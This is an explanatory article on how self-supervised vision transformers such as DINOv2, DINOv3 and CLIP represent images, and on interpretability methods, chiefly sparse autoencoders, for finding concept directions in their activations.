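# Explaining large vision models: concepts, geometry and generalisation

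## Vision models trained without labels, and what there is to explain

Large vision models are neural networks that convert an image into vectors of numbers, which much simpler programs can then use for many tasks. Earlier image classifiers learned from photographs that people had labelled. Self-supervised models learn from the images alone, through tasks that a computer can generate and score automatically. Meta developed one prominent family of these models, DINO. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on 142 million unlabelled images, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor with 6.7 billion parameters.

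After training, engineers can freeze the model's parameters and fit a single linear formula to the vectors it outputs. That formula is often enough to name the object in a photograph, outline it, or estimate how far away each surface is, even though the training used no labels for objects, outlines or distances. Researchers who study these models try to identify what the vectors contain that makes this possible.

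### How a vision transformer represents an image

Both models are vision transformers, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language processing. The network first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 14 × 14 gives a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches, each with 588 numbers (196 pixels in three colours). A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector, called the patch's token, of length 768 in the "Base" size. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so DINOv2 adds a learned position vector to each one.

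The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base size and 40 in the largest DINOv2. Each layer has an attention step and a feedforward step. In the attention step, the network computes a set of weights for each token, which are positive and sum to one, and uses them to average vectors derived from all the tokens in the image. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weights, and the layer adds their combined result to the token. The feedforward step applies the same small two-layer network to each token separately and adds the result to that token. Only attention moves information between tokens, so after a few layers a token still corresponds to one place in the image but may contain information from anywhere in it.

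The class token does not correspond to any location in the image. It starts as a learned vector, the same for every image, and gathers information through attention until it can represent the whole image. Register tokens are a later addition. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 had far greater length (norm) than the rest, and that these outliers mostly sat in uniform background. They trained linear classifiers on single tokens to test what information each kind held. The classifiers recovered a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. They identified the aircraft model in the picture 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token and 79.1% of the time from an outlier. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was reusing uninformative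 patches to store information about the whole image. When they added four register tokens for that purpose, the outliers disappeared.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed the main findings on the same DINOv2 model. They also found outliers in several small models, although the original account had tied outliers to large ones, and they consider the cause still unknown. Retraining may not be necessary, because *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to imitate registers by editing the activations of the neurons that create the outliers. With registers, the Base model keeps 261 tokens for a 224-pixel image: 256 patch tokens, four registers and the class token.

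### How DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn

DINOv2's training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Gradient descent adjusts the student. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's past parameters, so the teacher changes slowly and gives the student a steady target.

The first exercise concerns the whole image. The program cuts different crops from one picture and gives some to the student and others to the teacher. Each network passes its class token through a small extra network, the head, which outputs a score for each of about 128,000 "prototypes". These are categories without names, and training itself determines what they come to stand for. A softmax function turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, p_s for the student and p_t for the teacher, and the student's error is the cross-entropy

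L = −Σ p_t log p_s,

summed over the prototypes. Take three prototypes and a teacher output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A student output of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) costs 0.83, while (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) costs 1.97. To keep the error low, the student must give similar outputs for different parts of one scene. Both networks could achieve that by giving the same output for every image whatsoever, so a balancing step rescales the teacher's scores across each batch to spread images over the prototypes.

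In the second exercise, the program hides some of the student's patches but gives the teacher the whole crop. For each hidden patch, the student must match the teacher's prototype proportions rather than the pixels, which it can only do by inferring the missing content from its surroundings. When Oquab and colleagues left this exercise out, segmentation, the task of assigning a category to every pixel, fell from 47.1 to 44.2 on the benchmark ADE20k (the measure is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in per cent). Accuracy at naming objects fell by only half a point.

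A final term spreads the representations out. Each image receives a penalty of −log d, where d is the distance from its representation to the nearest other one in the batch, and the penalties are averaged over the batch. Halving d always adds 0.69 to an image's penalty, so images with nearly identical representations receive a large penalty. This term raised the score for retrieving photographs of the same Oxford landmark from 55.6 to 63.9 and left segmentation almost unchanged.

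Human choices about which pictures are worth having still influence this training, even though it uses no labels. A program picked most of the 142 million images from 1.2 billion web images because they resembled pictures in existing curated collections, including ImageNet, the standard benchmark for naming objects. On a test of plant and animal species, a model that Oquab and colleagues trained on the selected images scored 82.3%, compared with 68.0% for one trained on a random sample from the same web source. The species collection used in this test had played no part in the selection.

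When Siméoni and colleagues scaled this recipe up, accuracy at naming objects kept rising throughout training, but segmentation began to decline after about 200,000 steps. Patch tokens were growing more similar to the class token and less specific to their own location. Registers were already in place and token lengths stayed stable, so this was a different fault from the outliers. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, works on the table of similarities between all pairs of patches in an image (its Gram matrix). If X_S holds the student's patch vectors, scaled to length one, and X_G those of a reference network, the added penalty is

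‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

the sum of squared differences between the two tables. The reference is an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, which still had good local detail. The vectors themselves may move freely: rotating all of them together changes no similarity and costs nothing. The best version also fed the reference network images at double resolution. It lifted segmentation on ADE20k from 50.3 to 55.7 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 points.

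Preserving similarities within an image is not quite the same as preserving local information, though. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) separates two abilities: recovering a patch's appearance from its token, and matching the same point across two views. Anchoring to a checkpoint of the original DINO mainly improved matching in a Base-sized model. In a Large model, it improved appearance recovery in deep layers but did not consistently improve matching.

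### Models that learn from captions

The main alternative to this approach uses text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network encodes images and another encodes text, both as vectors in a shared space. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batch size of 32,768 gives about a billion pairings per batch. Its loss compares each true pairing with the false ones that share its image or text. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, which instead classifies each pairing separately as a match or not.

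Captions leave out most of what an image contains, so we would expect a model that learns from them to be weaker on spatial detail. However, the two families now share some training methods. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added a student–teacher task and masked patches, as in DINO, for the last fifth of training. Comparing SigLIP 2 with DINOv2 therefore no longer cleanly isolates the effect of learning with text.

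### Activation space and linear probes

A token's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers the model produces for it there. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the activation space, so questions about what the model represents become questions about where points lie in that space.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading information from a model's activations. It multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight, then adds the products and a constant, without changing the model. Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, x and y, and a probe for "rabbit" had learned the score 2x − y − 1. Two rabbit photographs at (2, 1) and (3, 2) score 2 and 3, while two dog photographs at (1, 3) and (0, 1) both score −2. The probe classifies a photograph as a rabbit if its score is positive, which means its point lies below the line y = 2x − 1.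 A new photograph at (2.5, 2) scores 2, so it is classified as a rabbit. To predict a quantity such as depth, the probe uses the score itself and not just its sign. For segmentation, the same probe scores every patch token.

A linear probe can fail even when the activations contain the information it is looking for. If the rabbits are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the dogs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the product xy is 1 for every rabbit and −1 for every dog, but no straight line separates the two groups. A probe's success is therefore evidence about how the activations are arranged as well as about what they contain.

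Siméoni and colleagues ran linear probes on several frozen models, three of which appear below. They tested the ImageNet probe, without retraining it, on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs.

| Frozen model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ObjectNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k segmentation (% overlap) | NYUv2 depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 66.4 | 49.5 | 0.372 |
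| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 79.0 | 55.9 | 0.309 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 78.6 | 42.7 | 0.494 |

The caption-trained model is slightly ahead at naming objects and well behind on segmentation and depth. The models also differ in their training images, and DINOv3 is several times larger than the other two, so we cannot tell from the table how much of any gap is due to the training objective. The scores measure how much a linear formula can extract from each model's features. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues found that retraining the entire network for ImageNet raised the score only about two points above the probe's.

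### Three questions, and four kinds of generalisation

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises a series of questions about DINOv2 that come down to three: what the model encodes, how that content is arranged in activation space, and why training without labels produces an arrangement that lets a simple readout generalise from few examples.

A model can generalise in several senses, which need not go together. The least demanding is generalising to new images of the same kind, as when a probe fitted to ImageNet's training photographs classifies its validation photographs. A second is generalising to new tasks, as when the model is kept frozen and a new probe learns to estimate depth or distinguish species. Only the representation carries over in this case, since the probe learns from examples of the new task.

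Generalising to new combinations of familiar concepts is harder. A colour probe trained only on red cars and blue birds can fail on a blue car, even if it is perfect on new red cars, because colour and object always occurred together in its training data. The benchmarks above mix familiar and unfamiliar combinations, so they do not isolate the ability to handle new ones.

Finally, in shifted data the categories stay the same but the kind of picture changes, for example from photographs to sketches or to unusually difficult cases. Accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of accuracy on shifted data. In tests by Oquab and colleagues, probes on the smallest and largest DINOv2 models scored 81.1% and 86.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 33.5% and 75.9% on ImageNet-A, a collection of hard examples. Shifts also occur without being designed. On photographs of household items from 54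 countries, the largest model's accuracy was 89.7% for Europe and 74.0% for Africa.

### Why heatmaps and single neurons fall short

The oldest way to explain an image model is a heatmap, which colours each region of the image by how much it matters to an output or how strongly the model responds there. Heatmaps are useful for catching gross errors, such as a classifier that depends on a watermark. But they don't show what the model is responding to within a region. A bright patch over a bird's head could be a response to the beak, the colour red, the texture of feathers or the edge against the sky.

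In a transformer, even the location can mislead, because attention moves information around the image. Outlier tokens are an extreme case. They tend to sit on blank background, but a classifier can identify an aircraft's model from just one of them. In a blog post, Fel and colleagues describe some patterns in DINOv2 that appear everywhere except on a particular object, but only if that object is in the picture. A heatmap of such a pattern highlights the background, so a reader would naturally mistake the pattern for a background detector.

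If heatmaps do not say what the model encodes, one might hope to read it off neuron by neuron, a neuron being one coordinate of the activation. Many neurons turn out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. There is also no strong reason to expect otherwise. Rotate every activation and rotate the probe's weights in the same way, and every score stays exactly as it was, although each individual coordinate now means something different. (The argument is weaker inside the feedforward step, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately.)

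The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern a direction instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three patterns using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Projecting the activation onto a pattern's direction gives 1 if only that pattern is present and −0.5 if only one of the others is, so a threshold at zero distinguishes the two cases. The first neuron responds to all three patterns, with a value of 1 for the first and −0.5 for each of the other two, so it cannot distinguish between those two. Patterns that occur together interfere with each other. When all three are present, their vectors cancel to zero and the activation is the same as for an empty image, so the scheme works only if few patterns are present at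 once.

A 768-dimensional space can hold a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, which keeps interference small. If DINOv2 represents patterns as such directions, there may be many more patterns than neurons, and nobody knows in advance which directions to look for. Sparse autoencoders are one method of searching for them.

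## Concepts as directions: dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large collection. The collection is called the dictionary, each vector is an atom, and the list of weights is the code. The case for using SAEs depends on the linear representation hypothesis, a claim about how networks store information.

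### The linear representation hypothesis

In their study of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues define the hypothesis for an activation a with n coordinates and a dictionary of m atoms, each of length one. The activation must equal

a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where d₁ to d_m are the atoms and z₁ to z_m are the code, under three conditions:

- Overcompleteness: there are many more atoms than dimensions (m ≫ n).
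- Near-orthogonality: the dictionary's coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, is at most some small number ε.
- Sparsity: at most k of the coefficients differ from zero, with k much smaller than m.

An overcomplete dictionary can represent features in superposition, but it also makes the code ambiguous, because many codes can produce the same activation. The three directions from the earlier superposition example, 120 degrees apart in the plane, can serve as atoms: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). The activation (−1, 1.732) is twice the second atom, so one code for it is (0, 2, 0). Because the three atoms sum to zero, the codes (1, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 5) produce the same activation. Sparsity removes the ambiguity, because (0, 2, 0) is the only one of these codes with a single active atom.

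Near-orthogonality makes the code easy to read. The simplest method is to take the dot product of the activation with each atom, which here gives −1, 2 and −1. The 2 is correct, and the two −1s are interference from atom 2. A threshold at zero removes them, as before, but it can fail once two atoms are active. If we add one unit of atom 1, the activation becomes (0, 1.732) and its code is (1, 2, 0), but the readings are 0, 1.5 and −1.5. Interference has made atom 1 appear inactive and reduced the reading for atom 2 by a quarter.

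In general, the reading for an atom is its true coefficient plus, for each other atom, that atom's coefficient times the cosine between the two. The error is therefore at most the coherence ε times the total size of the other coefficients. With eight active atoms of strength 1 and a coherence of 0.05, the reading of an active atom is off by at most 0.35. By the Welch bound, three atoms in a plane must have a coherence of at least 0.5. For 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, the bound rules out only values below 0.036.

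The definition doesn't specify k and ε, so the hypothesis can be tested only after someone chooses their values. Some formulations also require each atom to match a concept people can interpret. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out that this does not follow from the three conditions, since a dictionary could meet all of them and still mean nothing to people.

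### From hand-picked concepts to dictionary learning

Researchers were treating concepts as directions well before they applied SAEs to vision models. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. A user collects photographs of a concept, such as striped objects, along with some random photographs, and trains a linear probe to tell their activations apart. The probe's weights form a vector v, the concept activation vector, which points towards the striped side of the boundary. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the method calculates how fast the network's zebra score h rises when an activation moves a tiny step along v:

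S = ∇h · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive, so it is 0.8 if S is positive for 80 out of 100. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. On widely used classifiers, the method linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras. But it can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and collected pictures for.

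*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) automated the search for concepts with a method called ACE. ACE cuts the photographs of one class into segments, passes the segments through a network and clusters their activations. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so asphalt segments form a cluster. If grass appears in only one photograph, ACE discards it as an outlier. It treats the remaining clusters as concepts and ranks them by TCAV score. The user still has to choose the number of clusters. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that uses ACE, defaults to 10 per class, from 50 photographs that it segments at three resolutions.

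Clustering assigns each segment to one concept, even if the segment shows several. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which represents each activation as a weighted sum of concept vectors, with no negative numbers in the vectors or coefficients. CRAFT can also split a broad concept into narrower ones by factorizing again. In one example, a standard classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced the error to two concepts: "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow. The method needs activations without negative values, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) states. Many older networks meet this requirement, but the tokens of a vision transformer generally include negative values.

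Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these ways of extracting concepts all solve one problem. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix A, then look for codes Z and a dictionary D that minimise

‖A − ZD‖²,

the sum of the squared reconstruction errors. This is dictionary learning, which has a long history in signal processing, and the methods differ only in how they constrain Z and D. (TCAV belongs mainly to the next step, which is to score how much each atom matters to a prediction.) The 2023 comparison included the following results for ResNet50, an image classifier:

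| Method | Constraint | Relative error (lower is better) | Coefficients equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering (ACE) | exactly one atom per activation | 0.66 | 95% |
| Principal component analysis | atoms at right angles to each other | 0.54 | 0% |
| NMF (CRAFT) | no negative numbers | 0.57 | 44% |

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and no other method with the same number of atoms can have a lower reconstruction error. But it can miss a concept present in every photograph of a class, such as a dog's head, because that concept adds no variation within the class. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a neural network computes the codes, and at most k coefficients can be active. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the dictionary learning framework to concept bottleneck models, which learn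 their concepts from human labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE processes an activation in three steps. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b and applies a learned linear map, which gives one number per atom:

v = W(a − b) + e.

A selection step sets most of these numbers to zero, and the result is the code z. The decoder then adds up the active atoms and puts the offset back:

â = zD + b.

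Training adjusts W, e, b and D by gradient descent to make the squared error ‖a − â‖² small over many activations. It needs no labels.

SAE designs differ mainly in the selection step. The simplest design uses the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, and adds the penalty λ(z₁ + … + z_m) to the loss to push coefficients towards zero. This design must limit the length of the atoms, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms. JumpReLU also sets positive numbers to zero if they are below a threshold learned for each atom.

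TopK needs no sparsity penalty because it keeps only the k largest encoder outputs for each token. BatchTopK fixes only the average number kept per token. Suppose k is 2 and the encoder outputs (5, 4, 3) for one token and (2, 1, 0.5) for another. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest outputs across both tokens, so the first gets three atoms and the second gets one.

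This makes a token's code depend on the rest of its batch, which is undesirable after training. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) therefore switches to a fixed threshold for each atom, equal to the smallest positive value that survived selection, averaged over several batches. The paper's SAEs with k = 20 then had between 19 and 25 active atoms on average.

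Even with a perfect dictionary, a one-layer encoder does not always find the right code. The activation (x, y) = (0, 1.732) in the plane has the code (1, 2, 0), which uses atoms 1 and 2, and its first coefficient is x + 0.58y. When atom 1 occurs with atom 3 instead, the first coefficient is x − 0.58y. The encoder has only one formula per atom, so it must get some of these cases wrong. Matching-pursuit SAEs reduce the problem by choosing atoms one at a time and subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next.

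Fel and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on all 261 tokens that DINOv2 Base produces per image. The dictionary has 32,000 atoms, with an average of eight active per token, and explains more than 88% of the variance in the activations. They also required every atom to be a weighted average of real activations, because retraining an ordinary SAE tends to produce different atoms each time.

Some atoms end up unused. An atom that is never selected has no effect on any reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient to change it, and it can stay "dead" for the rest of training. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tried to limit dead atoms by introducing the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5% of training. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*,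 Filus and Pokuciński (2026) added a small loss to make dead atoms active again. Dead atoms are not always a serious problem. In one of Pach and colleagues' SAEs, only 10 of 12,288 atoms responded to fewer than 16 training images.

### Each design suits concepts of a particular shape

Besides affecting efficiency, the choice of selection step limits which concepts an SAE can isolate, according to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). An atom's receptive field is the set of activations for which its coefficient is positive. For an atom to represent a single concept, its receptive field has to include that concept's activations and exclude everything else. The selection step determines what shapes a receptive field can have, so it also determines what shapes of concept the SAE can capture. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence a duality.

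With ReLU, an atom's receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary, as with a linear probe. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat, so both suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all the others. With TopK, an atom is active only if its value is among the k largest. Its receptive field is therefore made of pyramid-shaped regions, which suit concepts that lie at different angles. TopK also uses k atoms for every activation, whether the concept varies along two dimensions or a hundred.

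Concepts that break these rules are easy to construct. For example, three small clusters could lie on a line, at (−3, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0). Any half-plane that contains the middle cluster also contains one of the outer two, so no ReLU atom can respond to the middle cluster alone. Comparing angles doesn't help either, because (1, 0) and (3, 0) lie in the same direction from the origin.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both weaknesses on artificial data. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of an atom's responses that are correct with the share of the cluster it finds, to measure how well the best atoms picked out a cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it could not. In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK accounted for 80% of a cluster's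 variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

They then designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two restrictions. Its encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to each learned prototype and gives positive coefficients to the nearest ones. The coefficients sum to one, and the number of active atoms can vary. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the easy and the hard cluster. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, it had the most class-specific atoms of the four designs, with perfect scores for a few classes, including French horns and gas pumps.

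The DINOv2 test shows that design matters on real activations, but it used only 200 atoms and treated each class as one concept. A dictionary with tens of thousands of atoms might cover an awkwardly shaped class with many small pieces, which would be a problem only for someone looking for one atom per class. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best design in general.

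In a ReLU or TopK SAE, doubling the code doubles the atoms' contribution, so the possible reconstructions form an unbounded cone. SpaDE's coefficients must sum to one, so its reconstructions stay inside the bounded region spanned by the atoms. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* as the difference between treating concepts as directions and treating them as points.

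### Measuring the quality of a dictionary

The basic measures are R² and the number of active atoms, and they pull against each other. Neither measures whether an atom stands for one thing. Pach and colleagues introduced the monosemanticity score for that purpose. They pass a large set of images through a separate encoder, usually DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity s_ij of every pair. They also record how strongly each image activates the atom, on a scale from 0 to 1. If t_i and t_j are the strengths for two images, the score is the weighted average

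Σ t_i t_j s_ij / Σ t_i t_j,

over all pairs of different images. Suppose three images activate an atom with strengths 1, 1 and 0.1, the first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The score is 0.77. If the third image also had a strength of 1, the score would fall to 0.37.

For SAEs on the last layer of CLIP, Pach and colleagues found the following trade-off:

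| Active atoms (k) | R² (%) | Mean monosemanticity | Highest monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Original neurons | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Wider dictionaries had some atoms with a score of 1.00, but the mean across atoms never rose above 0.23 with k = 20. The mean is more informative because an atom that responds to only two nearly identical photographs can score close to 1, and a dictionary with 65,536 atoms has many chances to include one. The score tracks human judgement to some extent. When people compared the top images of two neurons or atoms, they judged the images of the higher-scoring one to be more focused 79% of the time.

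The scores also depend heavily on the encoder used to compare the images. When Pach and colleagues used CLIP instead of DINOv2, the average for CLIP's original neurons rose from 0.01 to 0.48, and the averages for SAE atoms ranged from 0.52 to 0.63. Filus and Pokuciński explain that CLIP gives high scores even to unrelated images. Two images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP's space but only 0.07 in that of a small DINOv3 model. They propose comparing the sets of atoms that two images activate, which requires no outside encoder but evaluates an SAE using its own codes.

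The average monosemanticity score is hard to interpret without a random baseline, because it may not distinguish a trained SAE from a meaningless one. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that the score barely differed between trained SAEs on CLIP, an untrained SAE and random activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports a much clearer separation for DINOv3, with scores of 0.356 to 0.714, compared with 0.038 to 0.202 for a baseline with random weights. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the images and models differ and the baselines may not be equivalent.

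Klotz and colleagues instead start from human annotations. For each annotated attribute, such as a bird's spotted breast, they find up to three atoms that together respond to photographs that show it. They then use an image generator to change only that attribute in a photograph and check whether the matched atoms switch on or off accordingly. Scores on this second check were almost zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. For TopK SAEs on bird photographs, the match with annotations kept improving up to 2,048 atoms, but performance on the edited images peaked early and then dropped sharply. Some of the additional matches were probably due to backgrounds or other features that happened to occur with the attribute. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but they tested at most 4,096 atoms and used one vector per image, so the best size for a dictionary covering every patch token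 could be quite different.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared several measures across 27 SAEs trained on patch tokens from DINOv2, SigLIP and another vision transformer. R² was high in all of them, between 0.89 and 0.99, but it did not predict either of two interpretability scores. One was the monosemanticity score, and the other measures how well a language model can describe an atom and then predict its activations from the description. The two scores did not correlate with each other either.

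Their results are also relevant to the linear representation hypothesis, which requires both sparse codes and low coherence. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the sparsest codes, with 0.8% of atoms active, but their coherence was between 0.84 and 0.99. ReLU SAEs had a coherence of only 0.21 to 0.31, but about half their atoms were active. The low coherence of the ReLU dictionaries may not result from training. It was identical to four decimal places for two different models on three datasets, which suggests that the atoms stayed close to their random starting positions.

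None of the 27 SAEs therefore fits the hypothesis. This is limited evidence against it, because a suitable dictionary could exist that training did not find. Coherence is also a strict measure, since a single pair of duplicate atoms raises it to 1.

### Testing the codes on new kinds of images

Olson and colleagues tested whether codes are useful inputs to a classifier, especially when the kind of picture changes. They trained SAEs on the final class tokens of ImageNet photographs, using dictionaries with eight times as many atoms as dimensions. They fitted one linear classifier to the codes and another to the original activations, and tested both without retraining on four other collections: new photographs (V2), pencil sketches, deliberately hard photographs (ImageNet-A) and artistic renditions (ImageNet-R). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

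| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | V2 | Sketches | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 activations | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 codes | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP activations | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP codes | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |

Olson and colleagues' results on shifted data are mixed, although they conclude that SAE features improve generalisation. DINOv2's codes did better on three of the shifted collections but almost nine points worse on artistic renditions. CLIP's codes did worse on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and a ResNet's codes did worse on every test. The large drop on artistic renditions may have occurred because the SAE learned its dictionary from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, and so lacks atoms for some of what paintings and cartoons contain.

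The gains do not seem to come just from giving the classifier more inputs, since SAEs trained without the sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original activations. A more serious concern is that the baseline may be weak. Olson and colleagues note that they could not tune the classifiers extensively. When Oquab and colleagues fitted their own probe to the largest DINOv2, it scored 75.9% on ImageNet-A, far above the 58.2% for activations and the 61.8% for codes. The set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that a better probe on the original activations would improve accuracy more than the SAE did.

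A separate test gives better evidence that the atoms capture meaningful categories. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that groups several species under "whale", for example. Olson and colleagues counted the atoms whose active classes covered more than 99% of a WordNet category. Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, they found 479 such atoms, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions and none among the original neurons. Layer 36 had atoms for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. However, the 479 are only about 0.1% of all the atoms, and the test cannot detect concepts outside a hierarchy of object names, such as textures, parts and positions.

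## Whether the same concepts are found again across runs and across models

If a dictionary lists the concepts that a model has learned, training a second SAE on the same activations should produce roughly the same list. This is separate from whether other models have learned those concepts, since an unreliable method could return different lists for two models that share every concept, and a repeatable method could reveal no shared concepts at all.

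### Measuring agreement between two runs

SAE training starts from random numbers, so the atoms come out in a different order each time. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, therefore pair every atom of one run with a different atom of the other, and choose the pairing π with the highest average cosine:

stability = max over π of (1/m) Σ cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i)),

where m is the number of atoms. Suppose atom A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two atoms of another run, and atom B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Pairing A with its closest match leaves B with 0.1, an average of 0.5. The other pairing gives 0.8 twice, so the stability is 0.8.

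Fel and colleagues compared three SAE designs and two versions of NMF that accept negative activations. They applied all five methods to four vision models at five levels of sparsity, with four runs that differed only in the random seed. The SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than NMF but were less stable across runs. The table gives results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms, 90% of them inactive for a typical activation. The last row shows results for the remedy Fel and colleagues propose.

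| Method | R² (%) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9 | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9 | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.93 |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 as half the atoms returning and half being new. The average alone can't confirm this, because 2,000 pairs with a cosine of 0.5 each would give the same score. Counting matches avoids this ambiguity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the 131,000 atoms in a dictionary for the language model Llama 3 8B recurred with a different seed. TopK was less stable than ReLU there too.

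Two runs can find the same structure and still get a low stability score. Suppose a concept varies over a plane. One run might describe the plane with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The stability is only 0.71, although both pairs span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in SAEs. Individually, the unstable atoms had little effect on reconstructions or predictions, but they reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred across seeds.

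### Building atoms from real activations

An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere, even in a direction where no activation lies. Each gradient step pulls the atom towards the activations that use it, but a second term in the step depends on the current dictionary and therefore on the random start. Fel and colleagues suggest this second term may explain why different seeds lead to different atoms.

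Their archetypal SAE requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations. If the rows of A are activations, the dictionary is

D = WA,

where every row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to one. For the activations (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the atom (1.5, 1). No choice of weights gives (−1, 0) or (3, 3), because both lie outside the triangle that the three activations span. The encoder and the selection step stay the same, so the constraint works with TopK or any other design.

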